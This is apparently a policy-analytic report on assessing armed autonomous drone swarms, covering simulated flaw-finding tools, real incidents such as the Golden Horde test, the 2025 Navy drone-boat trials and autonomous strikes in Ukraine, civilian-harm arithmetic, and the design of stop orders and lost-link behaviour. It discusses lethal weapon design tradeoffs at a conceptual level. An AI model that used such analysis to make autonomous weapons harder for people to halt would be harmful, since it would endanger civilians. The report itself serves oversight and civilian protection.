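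They tested two widely used sets of flocking rules, named after their inventors, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. Their first tool, described in an earlier conference paper, found flaws in an average of 48.8 per cent of missions under the Vicsek rules and in none under the Olfati-Saber rules. The second tool found them in 60.2 per cent under the Vicsek rules and 86.5 per cent under the Olfati-Saber rules.

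The first tool found no flaws, and that result should worry an assessor. The second tool ran 100 missions in each of the same six configurations. An assessor who treated the first tool's result as 600 clean missions and applied the rule of three would have concluded that at most 0.5 per cent of missions were vulnerable. The second tool found flaws in 86.5 per cent, though the swarm's rules had not changed. A clean search is evidence of safety only if the search was good enough to find the flaws, and the best way to check that is to plant known flaws and see whether the tool finds them.

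With five drones and the larger of two position errors, the first tool found flaws in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search found them in 8 per cent. The tool had two kinds of guidance, one for choosing which drones to examine and one for adjusting the disturbance. With only the first it found flaws in 12 per cent of missions, and with only the second in 5 per cent. A poorly guided search can therefore reveal almost nothing, which makes it a problem to apply the rule of three to a weapon that an enemy will try to make fail.

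The second tool also found flaws more often in larger swarms:

| Flocking rules | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 28–49% | 42–65% | 83–94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 61–75% | 87–99% | 97–100% |

The lower figure in each cell is for the smaller position error. Yao and colleagues attribute the trend to crowding, since drones in a larger swarm fly closer together and have less room to avoid one another. If they are right, 40 drones spread over a wide area might do better than 15 in a tight formation, though they did not simulate a swarm of 40.

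The crashes had different causes under the two sets of rules. The Vicsek rules prioritise staying in formation over avoiding obstacles, so a drone following its neighbours flew into the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber rules have the opposite priority and allow a drone to stop. In some missions, one drone stopped in front of the obstacle and another ran into the stopped drone. An engineer who saw only the first kind of crash might have reversed the priorities, which would have caused the second kind instead.

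These percentages give the share of simulated missions in which a deliberate search found some way to cause a crash, so they are not accident rates, and the drones carried parcels. The method would also be harder to apply to unintended engagements. A tool that looks for crashes can measure the distance between a drone and an obstacle and keep changing the inputs to shrink it. To look for wrong attacks, it would need a similar running score for how close a drone came to attacking a bus, and simulated buses realistic enough that the real camera software would respond to them as it does to actual buses. The second tool also needed about four times as many runs as the first, because it examines every pair of drones. Five drones make 20 ordered pairs, and 40 make 1,560. Each simulated mission lasted two minutes, so one run per pair for 40 drones would take a single computer 52 hours, although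 several computers could share the work.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

All of these methods need someone to define failure. *AERoS* (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms) proposes a six-stage process for doing that, which Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted from guidance for machine learning. Engineers set the scope, write safety requirements for the swarm as a whole, specify the test data, design the behaviour, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces a written argument with evidence, and together these form a safety case that an outsider can check. If a later stage exposes a problem, the engineers go back to an earlier one.

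Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the process with robots that store and fetch jackets at a public event. One requirement is fewer than one high-impact collision per day when the robots have no faults. Others limit how far performance may fall when a tenth of the robots cannot communicate or half have motor faults. An assessor of an armed swarm could similarly demand one limit on unintended engagements when everything works, another when a tenth of the drones have lost their radios, and a third for the worst case. The army could then use the rule of three to calculate how many missions without an unintended engagement it needs to demonstrate each limit.

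Some of the cloakroom requirements are precise but impossible to test. One is that high-impact collisions must rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots are cut off. Even at a rate of one collision a day, a 0.1 per cent rise would add only one collision in 1,000 days. The ordinary variation over that period would be about 30 collisions, so no realistic trial could detect the difference.

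Two other requirements are more instructive when applied to the invented swarm. The first is that one trained person monitors between five and 20 cloakroom robots at a time. The invented operator has 40 drones, which also move much faster and carry explosives. The second is that the robots work only where every person carries a device that reports their location to the robots. Civilians in a war carry no such device. This second requirement is also the only one in its group that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check in their simulator.

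They recommend different methods for different problems. For faults with complicated physics, such as a damaged wheel, they prefer simulation or physical trials. To check how long robots stand still, they suggest a probabilistic model in which each robot switches between a few states, such as searching or waiting, with a set probability for each switch. Engineers can then calculate how likely the robots are to get stuck without observing every case. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, and for an armed swarm under attack many of those would be guesses.

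The process cannot make up for unrealistic tests. The simulator copied a laboratory four metres square, and Abeywickrama and colleagues accept that testing will still differ from daily use. They ask engineers to log the differences they expect, and to test the finished swarm only where they can shut down all of it in an emergency. They also say they have not yet worked through the whole process for any swarm. The process is best read as a list of documents that an assessor should ask to see, since a swarm can have all of them and still be dangerous.

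### Two bombs with the wrong software

Few failures of cooperating weapons are on public record, and one of the clearest comes from the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, which fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a seeker that homes on GPS jammers, and software for making joint decisions. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of them. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs made contact with each other and detected a jammer. Two other targets had higher priority under the rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, so the bombs jointly selected those.

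The bombs hit neither. They had the wrong software load, and the new target locations never reached their navigation systems. Both fell on what AFRL calls "a fail-safe target location".

AFRL describes no human action between release and impact. People had determined the outcome before take-off by choosing the rules and the fallback point and by loading the wrong software.

The fallback worked as intended, but it is easy to choose a harmless place for a bomb to land on a test range. In war, a field that was empty during planning may hold a refugee camp by the time the bombs arrive. This matters for the later choice of how a swarm should stop.

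The case is useful because the fault was in the connection between deciding and steering. The joint decision, which is the novel and worrying part of a swarm, went as planned. The decision software would probably have passed a simulation, and a record of the messages between the bombs might have looked perfect. A stop order could fail in the same way if every drone accepted the order and reported that it had stopped while its navigation system carried on towards the target. An assessor should therefore test the order from the operator's button to the movement of the drone's control surfaces, using the same software that the army will deploy.

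Checking one bomb against the other would not have helped, since the same error affected both. Inside Defense reported that AFRL then began fixing its software processes. AFRL (2021) describes the second flight, with four bombs in February 2021, as a success. In the last flight, in May, two F-16s released six bombs, and AFRL (2021) says that the flight met all three of its objectives. One failure in three flights would be unsurprising for any true failure rate between about 2 and 86 per cent. The Air Force also changed its procedures in between, so the flights provide almost no information about how often failures occur, although a good deal can be learned from them about one cause.

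### The drone-boat trials of 2025

The US Navy wants autonomous boats that can move in swarms without human command. Its trials off California had at least three serious failures between May and July 2025.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, a program made by the American company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, although idling sounds like a safe response to an instruction that a boat can't carry out. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. Four sailors wrote that without an immediate correction to the software there would be "extreme risk to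 force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said that the exercise had been safe. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's account that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed.

In the second failure, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command". The Navy would not say whether a person or a malfunction was responsible.

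According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was tied to one. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side at the end of the rope. After the support boat capsized, the drone turned back and headed for it at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his own vessel in the way while a third boat pulled the man out, and the whole incident took three minutes.

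The distance rule was reasonable on the open sea, but the boat could not obey it while tied to another vessel. The mistaken message matters even more for an override, because the operator lifted a limit by accident. Authentication would have let the message through, since it was not forged and he was presumably entitled to send it. The captain, who was nearest to the danger and saw it first, could not stop the drone. The Navy's programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

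In July a drone boat stalled during a demonstration. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters documented the collision from videos. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents involved a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software.

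The collision resembles the simulated one under the Olfati-Saber rules, in which one drone stopped and another ran into it. The causes may have been quite different, but in both cases stopping one machine endangered the rest. A test of a stop order should therefore include the case where only part of the swarm receives it.

Anduril complains that reporters single out a few failures from the thousands of tests it carries out every year. The company is right that the failure rate matters. Ten failures in 50 trials would produce the same headlines as ten in 50,000, and outsiders don't know which they are looking at. But a large total that mixes different drones, boats and software versions doesn't show how often any one of them fails. An assessor needs the complete log for the version that the army intends to use, including near misses and tests that ended harmlessly, because UNIDIR's definition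 of failure covers a machine that still works but in a very altered way. By that definition, the Golden Horde test was a failure, even though it hurt nobody.

The Navy has used an armed uncrewed boat in an exercise without waiting for such a record to become public. Manson writes that in the summer of 2025 the people behind the boat programme were not yet comfortable with putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Sandboxx (2026) reported that at the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, the same type of boat, this time running Lattice, served as an armed one-way attack craft against a decommissioned warship.

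### What light shows can teach

The public mostly sees large groups of drones at light shows. These drones are unarmed and normally fly paths written in advance, so their accidents are poor evidence about how machines behave when they choose targets together. The accidents are better evidence about how one cause can make many drones fail at once. At one show in Hong Kong, GPS jamming brought down 46 drones, according to Yao and colleagues. Jamming could affect all the drones directly, so no error had to spread from one to another.

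Calculations that treat each drone's failure as independent miss failures with a shared cause. If each of the 40 drones in the invented example had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its position on a mission, five or more would lose it together about once in 20,000 missions. One jammer could make all 40 lose their positions on the first day. Testers who wait for such a failure will probably never see it, so they have to cause it. They can jam the whole swarm at once on a closed range with dummy warheads, load last month's software on every drone, or have an operator send the wrong command at the worst moment, and then record where each drone goes.

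## Estimating the harm to civilians

To estimate civilian harm from a failure rate measured on a test range, an assessor also needs to know what the swarm will encounter in the search area. If the software mistakes one van in 50 for a military truck, the error is harmless in an empty desert but could kill more people than any other fault on a busy road.

### Wrong targets, bystanders and crashes

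Armies call unintended harm to civilians "collateral damage". A swarm can cause it in three ways. It may attack the wrong object, such as a bus that its software has classified as a troop carrier. It may attack the right object while civilians are beside it. Or one of its drones may miss, crash or fall, and explode in the wrong place. These need separate estimates because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, better recognition software would prevent the attack on the bus but would not stop a drone from falling on someone.

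Coordination can turn one wrong target into several if the drones copy one another's attacks.

Bystanders are at risk even when the software recognises its target perfectly. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, points out that such software reacts when it finds the pattern it has learned, regardless of who is standing nearby. Designers could add a second program that looks for people and estimates the danger to them, but in a swarm the separate estimates also have to be combined. Suppose each drone may attack a military vehicle if the chance of killing a bystander is no more than 10 per cent. If nineteen drones attack, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one kills a bystander is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86 per cent. A commander who accepted the limit for a single attack might not have accepted that risk for the whole mission.

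Some harm is missing from every drone's estimate. For example, two drones might each destroy a military lorry, one on each of the two roads out of a village. Each drone counts the people near its own lorry, but neither counts the patient whose ambulance can't get through because both roads are now blocked.

Crashes and falling wreckage can kill many people. In PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9*, a Russian regional governor blames debris from Ukrainian drones for six deaths and 40 injuries in a small town on the Black Sea, a claim that nobody has independently verified. A swarm makes crashes more dangerous if the same error can make many drones crash. If forty drones use the same map and it omits a new block of flats, they may all fly towards the building.

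### Why a third of the targets would be civilian

Suppose that the software in the invented example recognises 95 per cent of the 20 military vehicles and wrongly classifies 2 per cent of the 480 civilian ones as military. If one drone looks at each vehicle once, the expected results are

20 × 0.95 = 19 correct identifications

480 × 0.02 = 9.6 false identifications

Of the 28.6 vehicles that the software classifies as military, 9.6 (34 per cent) are civilian. A manufacturer could still honestly advertise that the software classifies 97.9 per cent of all 500 vehicles correctly, even though about a third of the swarm's targets would be civilian.

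The cause is the base rate, the share of military vehicles in the traffic. There are 24 civilian vehicles for every military one, so misidentifying even a small percentage of the civilian vehicles produces many false identifications compared with the 19 correct ones. In an area with 250 vehicles of each kind, the same software would make 237.5 correct identifications and five false ones, and only 2 per cent of its targets would be civilian. An assessor should therefore ask what mixture of vehicles the manufacturer used in its tests.

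The proportion of military vehicles among those remaining also falls during the mission. Once the swarm has destroyed 15 of the 20 military vehicles, a new scan of the whole area would produce fewer than five correct identifications and nearly ten false ones, so about two-thirds of the targets would be civilian. Once all 20 are destroyed, any new target is a misidentification. A stop order in the final ten minutes may therefore save more civilians per attack prevented than one in the first ten.

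To bring the civilian share down to 5 per cent on a single look, the software could falsely identify only one of the 480 civilian vehicles, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, testers would have to show it more than 1,400 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

Having three drones classify each vehicle can greatly reduce or greatly increase false alarms, depending on the rule for combining their classifications. The table uses the false-alarm rates calculated earlier for the two voting rules, 5.9 and 0.12 per cent.

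| Rule | Correct identifications | False identifications | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone looks once | 19 | 9.6 | 34% |
| Any one of three may attack | 20 | 28 | 59% |
| Two of three must agree | 19.9 | 0.6 | 3% |

The "any one may attack" rule is worse for the army too. It produces 48 targets for 40 drones. If the drones split up among them at random, they hit about 17 military vehicles, fewer than the 19 they could have attacked after a single look.

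### What the independence assumption hides

The 0.6 in the table depends on three drones making their mistakes independently. It rises to about 1.4 if a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, and to 9.6 if all of them do.

The number of times the drones look also matters. Forty drones circling for half an hour may see the same car ten times. If any two false alarms in those ten looks are enough for an attack, the expected number of false identifications rises from 0.6 to 7.8, even if the errors are independent. To evaluate a rule that two drones must agree, an assessor therefore also has to know how many drones can vote and whether the software keeps old votes.

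An average can also hide rare but severe failures. If errors are independent, a single look at each vehicle would produce between four and 16 false identifications on almost every mission. Suppose instead that the software works perfectly on 98 missions out of 100, and that on the other two, low sun makes it classify every civilian vehicle as military. The average would still be 9.6 false identifications per mission, but on those two missions nearly all 40 attacks would hit civilians, with or without voting. Testers who flew 30 missions would have a better than even chance of never seeing this failure.

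### From vehicles to people

A false identification does not always kill someone, so a rough count of casualties requires three more invented assumptions. First, 80 per cent of attacks hit their target, and each hit on a civilian vehicle harms the two people inside. Second, each hit on a military vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of harming one bystander. Third, every drone that misses, or finds no target and comes down still armed, has a 10 per cent chance of harming one person.

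| Route | One drone looks once | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 15.4 people | 0.9 |
| Bystanders | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Misses and crashes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Total | 18.6 | 4.9 |

Voting cuts the total harm by almost three-quarters, but it raises the harm from misses and crashes because a stricter rule leaves more drones without a target. About 20 of the 40 drones are still armed when they come down at the end of the mission, compared with 11 after a single look. Once recognition is good, misses and crashes cause nearly half of the remaining harm, so it would be a mistake to spend more money on the recognition software.

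### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

A crash also caused the deaths in the best-documented case of civilians killed by a drone that chose its own aim point. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes the attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The weapon was a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

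People chose a petrol station as the destination, and the drone navigated by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, onboard software was supposed to pick the exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

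The first official account was different. In prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the head of the regional administration reports two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and says the drone hit the grounds of the station. Statistics compiled from same-day reports would have missed one of the three deaths and recorded a crash as a hit.

The claim that software chose the aim point depends on the small Nvidia computer inside the drones. The drones had no antennas, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, this alone would not prove the claim, since a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian specialists say they found both the terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object the drone should attack. Nvidia confirmed that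 the modules in the photographs were its own. However, those photographs show two other drones that failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

The account is plausible and detailed, but the people who read the code belong to one side of the war, and nobody has published the code. Many outlets have repeated the story, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but they rely on the same New York Times report and so don't independently confirm it. The claim also became broader as it was repeated. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. By the time the story reached 24ur through an Austrian newspaper, it was described as the first case in the world.

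The attack is weak evidence about swarms because nobody has established that the six drones coordinated. On present evidence, they only flew to the same place. Radio silence doesn't rule out coordination, since the V2U may coordinate by sight, but no published account describes one Molniya reacting to another.

Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. People had selected a civilian target, and as far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake it for a military one. Better recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit that target. The three people died because the drone could not get past a building. It had no antenna, so it could not have received a stop order even if someone in Russia had seen them and wanted to send one.

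The city's defences make future harm harder to estimate. They now include roughly 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If the sheeting works, the drone still carries a warhead and has to come down. The public has not seen the rules that determine whether it then circles, dives or attacks something else that resembles a tank. Some of the drones in these tests hit the ground without exploding, which leaves a live warhead in the street.

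### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist about an attack in which people had left even more to the machines. It was a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched a set area and attacked what it found. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the drones had hit targets including "a couple of soldiers, one truck", a quote repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian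 soldiers* (2026).

Almost all the information about this test comes from one man whose company supplied the technology. He did not oversee the test, and there is no recording of the attacks. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that stretch of front, so bodies found later don't reliably show which weapon killed them. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a "small swarm", but the published accounts mention no communication among them.

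Even if the account of the test is accurate, an assessor can't calculate an error rate from it. If each drone hit one target, two soldiers and a truck would account for three drones, and nobody has said what happened to the other seven. They may have struck the same targets, crashed or attacked something that the piloted drones didn't find. Kokhanovskyy's description, "everything it sees will be killed", leaves it unclear whether the software tried to tell soldiers from civilians. No one compared the drones with human pilots either, as UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* mentions in its summary of an Ars Technica article.

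More tests of this kind might not produce better evidence. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. An onboard recorder would help only if it survived the explosion, and jamming would block the radio link a drone needs to transmit pictures before impact.

### Mass destruction or greater precision

Kallenborn (2020) argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that armed swarms which choose their own targets belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because they may be numerous enough to kill on a huge scale and can't adequately tell civilians from soldiers. He reasons that a person can't control a truly massive swarm, so the machines will probably have to move and choose targets on their own.

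Kallenborn needs both parts because the usual definitions don't work well. A study he cites found that the American government alone used 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction. Some list types of weapon, which gives no reason for adding a new one. Others go by the size of the effect, and these would include large conventional bombs and the airliners of 11 September 2001. He expects swarms to be highly effective against poorly protected targets but a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons, because there are many ways to defend against them.

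The invented swarm is far too small to fit Kallenborn's description. Its forty drones, with one attack each, could kill perhaps 400 people if each hit a minibus carrying ten passengers. That would be an atrocity, but an ordinary air raid can kill as many. He is concerned about an army launching thousands of drones, and the potential death toll does rise with the number launched.

His claim about discrimination is weaker because it treats a swarm's ability to discriminate as fixed, when an assessor can measure it. In the invented example, changing only the voting rule reduces the civilian share of targets from 59 to 3 per cent. But if drones make the same mistakes, he may be right about large swarms in particular, because voting would then fail to make them safer.

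His argument is also in tension with the fear that inspired it. He opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill chosen people. Those drones discriminate extremely well, and they are frightening because someone has directed them to kill civilians. Better recognition would make them more dangerous.

The opposing view is that machine targeting could spare civilians. Some experts, whom Kramer does not name, argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. A drone with a camera can check its target before it strikes, which an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot do. Opponents reply that without a person to intervene, drones may be more prone to mistakes such as failing to tell civilians from combatants. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, adds in the 24ur article that a human pilot can hesitate or change his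 mind at the last moment.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the swarm with different alternatives. The swarm might well be safer than artillery and more dangerous than a drone with a careful pilot. An assessor should ask what the army would do if it didn't have the swarm. In a jammed area where piloted drones can't fly, it may use artillery. Elsewhere it may use a piloted drone or not attack at all.

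Precision also protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. A UN commission found that Russian forces had deliberately targeted civilians with drones in the Kherson region and killed nearly 150 people, as The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone unit after Kherson infant killed* reports. An army may also attack more often because its weapons are more precise. If a swarm halves the civilian harm per attack but the army attacks three times as often, total harm rises by half.

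Good data could settle a large part of the dispute. For every drone launched, including those that hit nothing, researchers would need to know what the software identified, what the object was, who was nearby and where the drone came down. To calculate a false-alarm rate, they would also need the number of civilian vehicles that the drones detected but did not attack, which investigators cannot determine by examining impact sites. They would need the same records for piloted drones and artillery used against similar targets, with casualty counts from someone other than the attacker.

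If piloted drones harmed a civilian in 10 per cent of attacks and a swarm did so in 5 per cent, researchers would need about 430 attacks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need more if drones on the same mission shared errors. To test Kallenborn's claim, they would also have to compare the worst missions, rather than the average ones, among swarms of increasing size. If the worst mission of a 400-drone swarm harms at least about ten times as many civilians as that of a 40-drone swarm, he has a strong case. If cross-checking keeps the number nearly level as swarms grow, the case for precision is stronger. No army has published such figures for a swarm of any size.

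## Choosing how the swarm stops

The harm from a fault depends on how long the swarm keeps attacking afterwards. In the invented example, 40 attacks over 30 minutes is one every 45 seconds. An operator can end the attacks with a stop order. The army can also make them end without one, by issuing a permission to attack that expires or by setting limits before launch. The main difference between these designs is how the swarm behaves when the radio fails.

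A drone usually can't tell whether its radio has gone quiet because an enemy jammed the link, a hill blocked the signal or an antenna broke. Designers could add a jamming detector and a rule such as "carry on if jammed, stop if broken", but the drone would then keep attacking based on a guess. Designers normally have to choose one response for both jamming and accidents. Accidental signal losses tend to be short or to affect a single drone, whereas an enemy will try to jam the whole swarm at the worst moment.

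### A stop order

When the operator presses the stop button, the ground station transmits the order. Each drone checks that the order is genuine, starts no new attack and reports that it has stopped. The military advantage is that the swarm fights at full strength until someone orders it to stop.

If the enemy jams the link at minute 10, the swarm has made about 13 attacks and can still make about 27. Not all of those would be errors, and the jamming matters only if the operator would have stopped the swarm. But an operator who sees buses of evacuees arrive at minute 11 cannot stop the swarm during the remaining 19 minutes. Equipment failures can also cut drones off from the operator. If one drone's radio breaks, that drone can still make one attack, but if the ground station's transmitter breaks, the swarm can still make all 27.

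### A permission that expires

If the swarm's permission to attack expires unless renewed, the drones stop starting new attacks soon after they lose contact with the ground station. Suppose the station sends a renewal every 10 seconds and each renewal is valid for 60 seconds. Each drone counts down on its own clock and starts no new attack after the count reaches zero. If jamming begins at minute 10, the swarm has at most one more minute to start attacks, which is enough for one or two instead of 27.

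While the link works, the swarm can take up to a minute to stop after the operator stops renewing, so this design still needs a stop order for emergencies. If a computer sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the radio works, and they would continue even if the operator had been killed. Trains guard against a similar problem with a "dead man's handle", which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. A swarm's operator could press a button once a minute, although after 20 presses this may have become a habit.

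The permission must last long enough that ordinary radio trouble doesn't cause it to lapse. The table assumes that each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others.

| Length of permission | Attacks still possible after jamming starts | Accidental lapses per drone per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | None or one | 1.6 |
| 60 seconds | One or two | 0.0002 |
| 5 minutes | Six or seven | Practically none |
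| No expiry | About 27 | None |

In practice, messages are lost in blocks, so a 60-second permission is a worse compromise than it looks. A drone that spends 90 seconds behind a ridge misses nine renewals in a row and loses its permission. To choose the length, engineers need to know how long outages last, and they can't work that out from the percentage of lost messages.

If drones forward renewals to one another and each restarts its 60-second count whenever it receives one, forty drones cut off from their operator could keep renewing one another's permission until the end of the mission. Every renewal therefore has to carry the time the operator sent it, so that each drone counts its 60 seconds from then.

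### Limits fixed before launch

Limits on area, time, type of target and number of attacks need no radio link. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue that users can predict a weapon's effects only if they can restrict where it operates, for how long and against what. They note that some weapons require the user to set new limits for each mission, while others offer preset modes. Having to set new limits makes the user think about what the particular mission needs.

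The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the area limit is new, since the 2012 version mentioned only time. If a drone can't stay within these limits and jamming blocks input from its operator, it can comply only by ending the attack.

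Neither jamming at minute 10 nor a broken radio changes these limits. If the army has set the mission to end at minute 15, the swarm can make about seven more attacks with or without a link. While the link works, the operator can still send a stop order.

Fixed limits can also fail, because each relies on a measurement. The area limit fails if the drone miscalculates its position, which an enemy can cause by interfering with satellite navigation. The limit on target types relies on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. At Camp Blanding, the software proposed targets that were both civilian and outside the designated area.

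A swarm can enforce a shared limit on the number of attacks only while its drones can communicate. Suppose the limit is 20 and jamming splits the swarm into two groups after 13 attacks. Each group has counted 13 and may make seven more, for a total of 27. Authorising only 20 drones to attack, once each, would prevent this, but the army would lose an attack whenever the enemy shot down one of those drones before it had attacked.

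Circumstances can also change after a limit is set. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive lets an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not a general class such as one model of tank, and it doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. Someone could decide on the spot if the link to the swarm still worked, but otherwise the decision has to be programmed into the software before launch.

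### What jamming gives the enemy

An enemy who learns that the swarm disarms itself after a minute without a signal can stop it by jamming, without shooting down any drones. Jamming from minute 10 prevents about 25 attacks, and jamming from the start prevents nearly all of them.

Militaries resist the design for this reason. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, which places the accountable human decision before the weapon's launch, points out that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Under the directive, designers should minimise failures, but this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that says the speed of future warfare may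 require "completely autonomous systems".

The objection is strong, but jamming also has drawbacks for the enemy. A jammer has to keep transmitting, which gives away its position and may disrupt the enemy's own radios. The enemy also has to block the link for the whole mission, because if a renewal gets through at minute 14, the drones can resume while their batteries last.

One compromise lets a drone that has lost its link finish an attack the operator has approved, but not choose a new target. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2023 version omits that sentence but still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The technology for this compromise exists, since early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, could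 pursue a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security.

If the operator in the invented example had approved three targets before the jamming started, the swarm could make three more attacks instead of 27. The compromise is less attractive to an army that bought the swarm to find targets by itself. It also does not remove all danger, because a bus may pull up beside an approved target after the link is lost.

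### What the drones do next

A swarm that stops attacking at minute 10 still has about 27 armed drones in the air. Their lost-link behaviour determines where the warheads end up.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone may fly out of the jamming and regain its link | A live warhead flies back over the army's own troops and may lead the enemy to the launch site |
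| Circle | The link has time to recover | Armed drones stay above people until their batteries run low |
| Land | The descent is controlled | Civilians or enemy soldiers may find a live warhead |
| Self-destruct | Little remains for the enemy to capture | Fragments fall on whoever is below, and a failed charge leaves a dud |
| Continue | The mission survives the jamming | Nobody can correct a wrong target |

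Most of these are only the first step of a plan. Circling has to end in one of the other four. A drone that needs ten minutes to fly home has to leave while it still has ten minutes of battery, so it can't wait indefinitely for the link. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may not find its way back. Landing at a preselected place has the same weakness as the Golden Horde fallback point, since the place may no longer be empty.

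The best-known examples use the last behaviour. The drones in Ukraine's Spider Web operation could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, and the V2U can reportedly select and attack a target without an operator. Some analysts believe the Turkish Kargu-2 did the same in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its possible use there against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that it was fully autonomous.

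The casualty assumptions from the invented example allow a rough comparison. A drone that comes down armed has a 10 per cent chance of harming one person, and the table adds a case in which disabling the warhead cuts that to 1 per cent. If the swarm of 27 drones continues, it would find about 15 targets if one drone looks at each vehicle, or about seven if two of three must agree. The remaining drones would come down armed.

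| What happens after minute 10 | One drone looks once | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm continues | 10.5 people harmed | 3.0 |
| It stops and comes down armed | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| It stops and comes down with disabled warheads | 0.3 | 0.3 |

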